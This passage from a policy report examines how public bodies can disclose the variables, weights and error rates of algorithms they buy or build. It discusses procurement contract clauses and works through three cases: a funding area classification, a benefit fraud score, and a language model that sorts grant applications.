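| Cryptographic proof | That the body used the model it declared | Everyone | Computing time; no evidence that the rule is good |
| The public body's own open system | Everything except personal data | Everyone | Skilled staff and regular updates |

**Full publication** suits systems with few variables and little private data. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* proposes it for sentencing algorithms, including their variable weights and anonymised training data. The weights of a points table are easy to release, but the training data is harder because someone who knows a few facts about a defendant may recognise the record even without a name.

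If a public body publishes everything except the data it bought, roughly as Singleton and Longley did for London's workplaces, readers can still see the variables and the method.

A **working copy** lets people test a system they couldn't understand by reading it. The drug company Eisai won one from NICE in court. But Kroll and colleagues rank testing from the outside as the least powerful way to check software. As variables are added, the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large to test. With 30 yes-or-no variables, there are about a billion, and a computer that tests 1,000 a second needs 12 days to try them all. With 60 variables, it needs about 37 million years. Testers therefore have to choose their cases, and they may miss an unusual combination that produces an absurd score.

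A simple score such as the Austrian one would also give away its weights to anyone who could test it freely.

**Confidential inspection** can cover even the bought data. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) warn that inspectors have interests of their own. For example, an auditor may be lenient with the body that pays its fees. They therefore consider publication best, with inspection as a substitute where publishing the details would help cheats or competitors.

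They would also release information in stages. Every public body would first publish its error rates, overall and for the main groups, and how its decisions are distributed across those groups. If these figures showed a large gap that the body could not justify, it would have to disclose more. A body that could not produce error rates would fail the minimum standard, and policymakers might ban the system.

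This approach avoids deciding in advance how much of each model should stay secret. But it depends heavily on the first set of figures, and a public body could choose a flattering way to calculate them, so the rule should fix the method or at least require the body to publish it. Cofone and Strandburg consider these figures free of any legitimate gaming or trade secrecy concern. That is mostly right, but figures for very small groups can still expose individuals.

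When a public body builds its own system, no vendor can object to disclosure, but the body may still prefer secrecy, as Spain's government did with BOSCO. *Political Framework of Digital Rights for the public buyer* (van de Fliert, 2021) advises cities to set the same transparency requirements for algorithms they develop themselves as for those they buy.

### Settling the terms before choosing a vendor

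A public body can secure most of these rights in the purchase contract, and the best time to ask for them is before it picks a vendor. If the tender documents state that the buyer will publish the variables, bidders can include this in their price or decide not to bid. Once a council has moved all its cases onto one company's system, the company can refuse or charge extra. Cities Today reports that cities trying to be open about their algorithms have met restrictive confidentiality clauses.

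Amsterdam drew up standard contract terms to deal with this. An early draft, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI voor het rechtvaardig gebruik*, covered software that automatically makes predictions, takes decisions or gives advice using data analysis, statistics or self-learning logic. This definition is wide enough to include a computerised points table, which the EU's AI Act leaves out if people wrote the table's rules.

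Legal AIR's *AI systems in procurement* explains that the city distinguishes technical transparency, or how a system works, from procedural transparency, which covers its purpose and how its makers built it. Terms that use this distinction vary in strictness. Those in NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems* require a supplier to reveal technical details only for an audit or when officials need them to explain the system, because many companies treat these details as trade secrets. The requirements in U4SSC's *Redefining smart city platforms* give the buyer the full source code and model so that it can explain the model to residents, which is a weaker right than the right to publish it.

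More than 40 experts reviewed Amsterdam's clauses to draft a standard for the whole EU, according to Living-in.EU's *Supporting the responsible use of AI in European local authorities*. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) now offer buyers a longer set, though as a working document and not as official policy. The main terms on disclosure are:

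- The vendor documents the system's general logic, the relevance of the different parameters and its accuracy for particular groups.
- The vendor tests the system in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks.
- The buyer can order an audit once a year or after a substantial change, and can publish the conclusions. It pays the auditor and a reasonable fee to the vendor, but owes the vendor nothing if the audit finds that the vendor broke its obligations.
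- *Optional:* the buyer can publish the documentation, for example in a register.
- *Optional:* the vendor supplies whatever the buyer needs to explain a decision, including source code and data, and the buyer can pass this to the affected person as far as necessary.

A buyer that leaves out the first optional term would receive the documentation but have no clear right to release it. The clauses also let a public body include systems that do not legally count as AI, so they could cover a points table.

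In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells objects that the clauses leave the hard parts to the buyer. For example, the annex for the required levels of accuracy is blank. He thinks very few buyers have the skill to fill in such annexes well, and that those few would probably have written similar terms anyway. He would rather have an independent authority approve purchases of AI. His criticism is fair, but even a weak buyer is better off with a right to publish an audit's conclusions.

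British guidance offers buyers even less help with disclosure. The UK Government's *PPN 017* (2025), a note for central government, suggests asking bidders whether and how their product uses AI. None of its sample questions covers variables, weights or error rates. Under the note, buyers should not score the answers to these questions, but they may write and score their own.

A buyer that wanted all three disclosures could add terms like these:

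- The buyer may publish the name, definition and source of every variable, including those inside any score the vendor has bought from someone else.
- The buyer may publish the weights and thresholds, except for parts that the vendor identified as trade secrets in its bid, with reasons.
- The buyer keeps a record of every score and later outcome, and may publish any figures it calculates from them.
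- The vendor supplies a working copy of each version and keeps it available for as long as people can challenge decisions based on it.

The buyer could also ask each bidder for two prices, one for keeping the weights secret and one for publishing them. If a vendor quotes £100,000 and £130,000, the buyer knows that secrecy is worth £30,000 to that vendor and can decide whether publication is worth paying that much more.

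### Three test cases

The table applies these options to three kinds of system. The fraud score and the sorting model are invented examples.

| | Area classification that allocates funds | Benefit fraud score | Language model that sorts applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Publish all | Publish, with narrow exceptions | Publish the kinds of document and data; no complete list exists |
| Weights | Publish the class averages and the funding formula | Inspect in confidence; publish old versions | Publish the model version and, after each round, the prompt |
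| Within-class variation | Publish each area's distance from every class | Publish outcomes by band and group | Publish disagreements with staff and between repeated runs |
| Still secret | Any bought data | Current model, thresholds, case records | Vendor's weights and training data, applicants' letters |

### An area classification that allocates funds

A public body can make all three disclosures if it uses an open classification. The OAC's method has no explicit weights, but readers can place an area in one of the eight main classes of the 2011 edition if they have the class averages. There are 480 of these averages, one for each of the 60 variables in each class. Readers also need the highest and lowest value of each variable to put the area's figures on the same scale.

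Distances matter more here than in a crime table because they show how much money depends on near-ties between classes. Suppose 30% of a police area's residents live in "Hard Pressed" neighbourhoods, and a sixth of those residents, or 5% of the total, live in neighbourhoods that nearly fell into a class with no weight in the formula. Moving those neighbourhoods into that class would lower the area's score by about 0.19 per resident. The government could publish the equivalent figure for every force.

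If a public body buys a classification such as Acorn, the vendor's private data would remain secret. The class of each neighbourhood might too, since that is what the vendor sells. The Home Office could still publish the share of each force's residents in the two classes its formula uses, and state which edition of Acorn they come from. Police commissioners could then use these 86 numbers to repeat the calculation without a licence, but they could not check the shares.

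### A benefit fraud score

A benefits department that uses boosted trees to choose claims for investigation could publish most of the variables, given how little the Indonesian households changed their answers when they knew the questions. To withhold a variable, the department should have to explain how claimants could change it and why staff would not notice. British tribunals have not insisted on such an explanation for each variable, so the rule would have to require it.

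The trained model and the threshold could stay confidential while they are in use. An auditor could inspect them, and approved researchers could run tests on the department's own computers, as Lighthouse did through Amsterdam's staff. The department could publish a cryptographic commitment to each version when it starts using it, and release the model a year or two after replacing it. Outsiders could then check that the released model matches the one the department committed to.

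CNAF has gone further and published the coefficients of its new model. If CNAF's checks keep finding overpayments as often as before, other agencies will find it harder to defend secrecy. The comparison is imperfect because CNAF looks for all overpayments, including those caused by honest mistakes, which people do not try to hide.

Within-class variation is the easiest part to publish, if the department also checks some claims at random. If the model flags 1,000 of 50,000 claims and investigators find problems in 320, the hit rate is 32%. If staff also check 500 unflagged claims and find problems in 25, or 5%, the model has probably missed about 2,450 of the other 49,000 and caught only about 12% of all claims with problems. Because the random sample is small, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 1,700 to 3,600.

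A fraudster could not use these figures to avoid a flag. The random checks would, however, burden 475 people whose claims were fine. A short check of documents would be easier to justify than a home visit.

### A language model that sorts applications

Suppose a council rents a language model to sort grant applications into "fund", "discuss" and "reject" before staff decide. The council can publish the criteria, the kinds of document the model reads and any text the program cuts off. It cannot list every variable, and the vendor would keep the model's weights secret.

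The council could also publish the prompt without helping applicants to tune their letters to it, by using Kroll and colleagues' commitments:

1. Before applications open, the council publishes the criteria and a commitment to the prompt.
2. Staff and the model assess the applications.
3. After the decisions, the council releases the prompt and the key, and anyone can check that they match the commitment.

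Applicants cannot see the prompt's wording in time to exploit it, and the council cannot secretly change it after seeing who applied. This works best in the first round. In later rounds, the council has to write a new prompt each time or accept that applicants know roughly what it looks like.

The commitment would not show that the vendor ran the model it named. A zero-knowledge proof could, but only the vendor could provide one, because the model runs on the vendor's computers. The council could make a rougher check by sending the same 200 invented applications every month. If 97% of the answers usually match the previous month's and one month only 80% do, the vendor has probably changed something. If the council chose a model whose weights anyone can download, it could keep the file and let outsiders run the same version.

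No later outcome shows which applications deserved money, so the council could have staff sort a random sample without seeing the model's answers. It could then publish how often staff and the model disagreed in each class and for each group of applicants. If staff would have funded 15 of 100 sampled applications that the model put in "reject", the share among all the applications it put there is probably between 9% and 23%. Staff may have the same biases as the model, so agreement would not prove that the model was right. The council should therefore also publish how many applications change class when it runs the model twice, or when it changes only the applicant's name.
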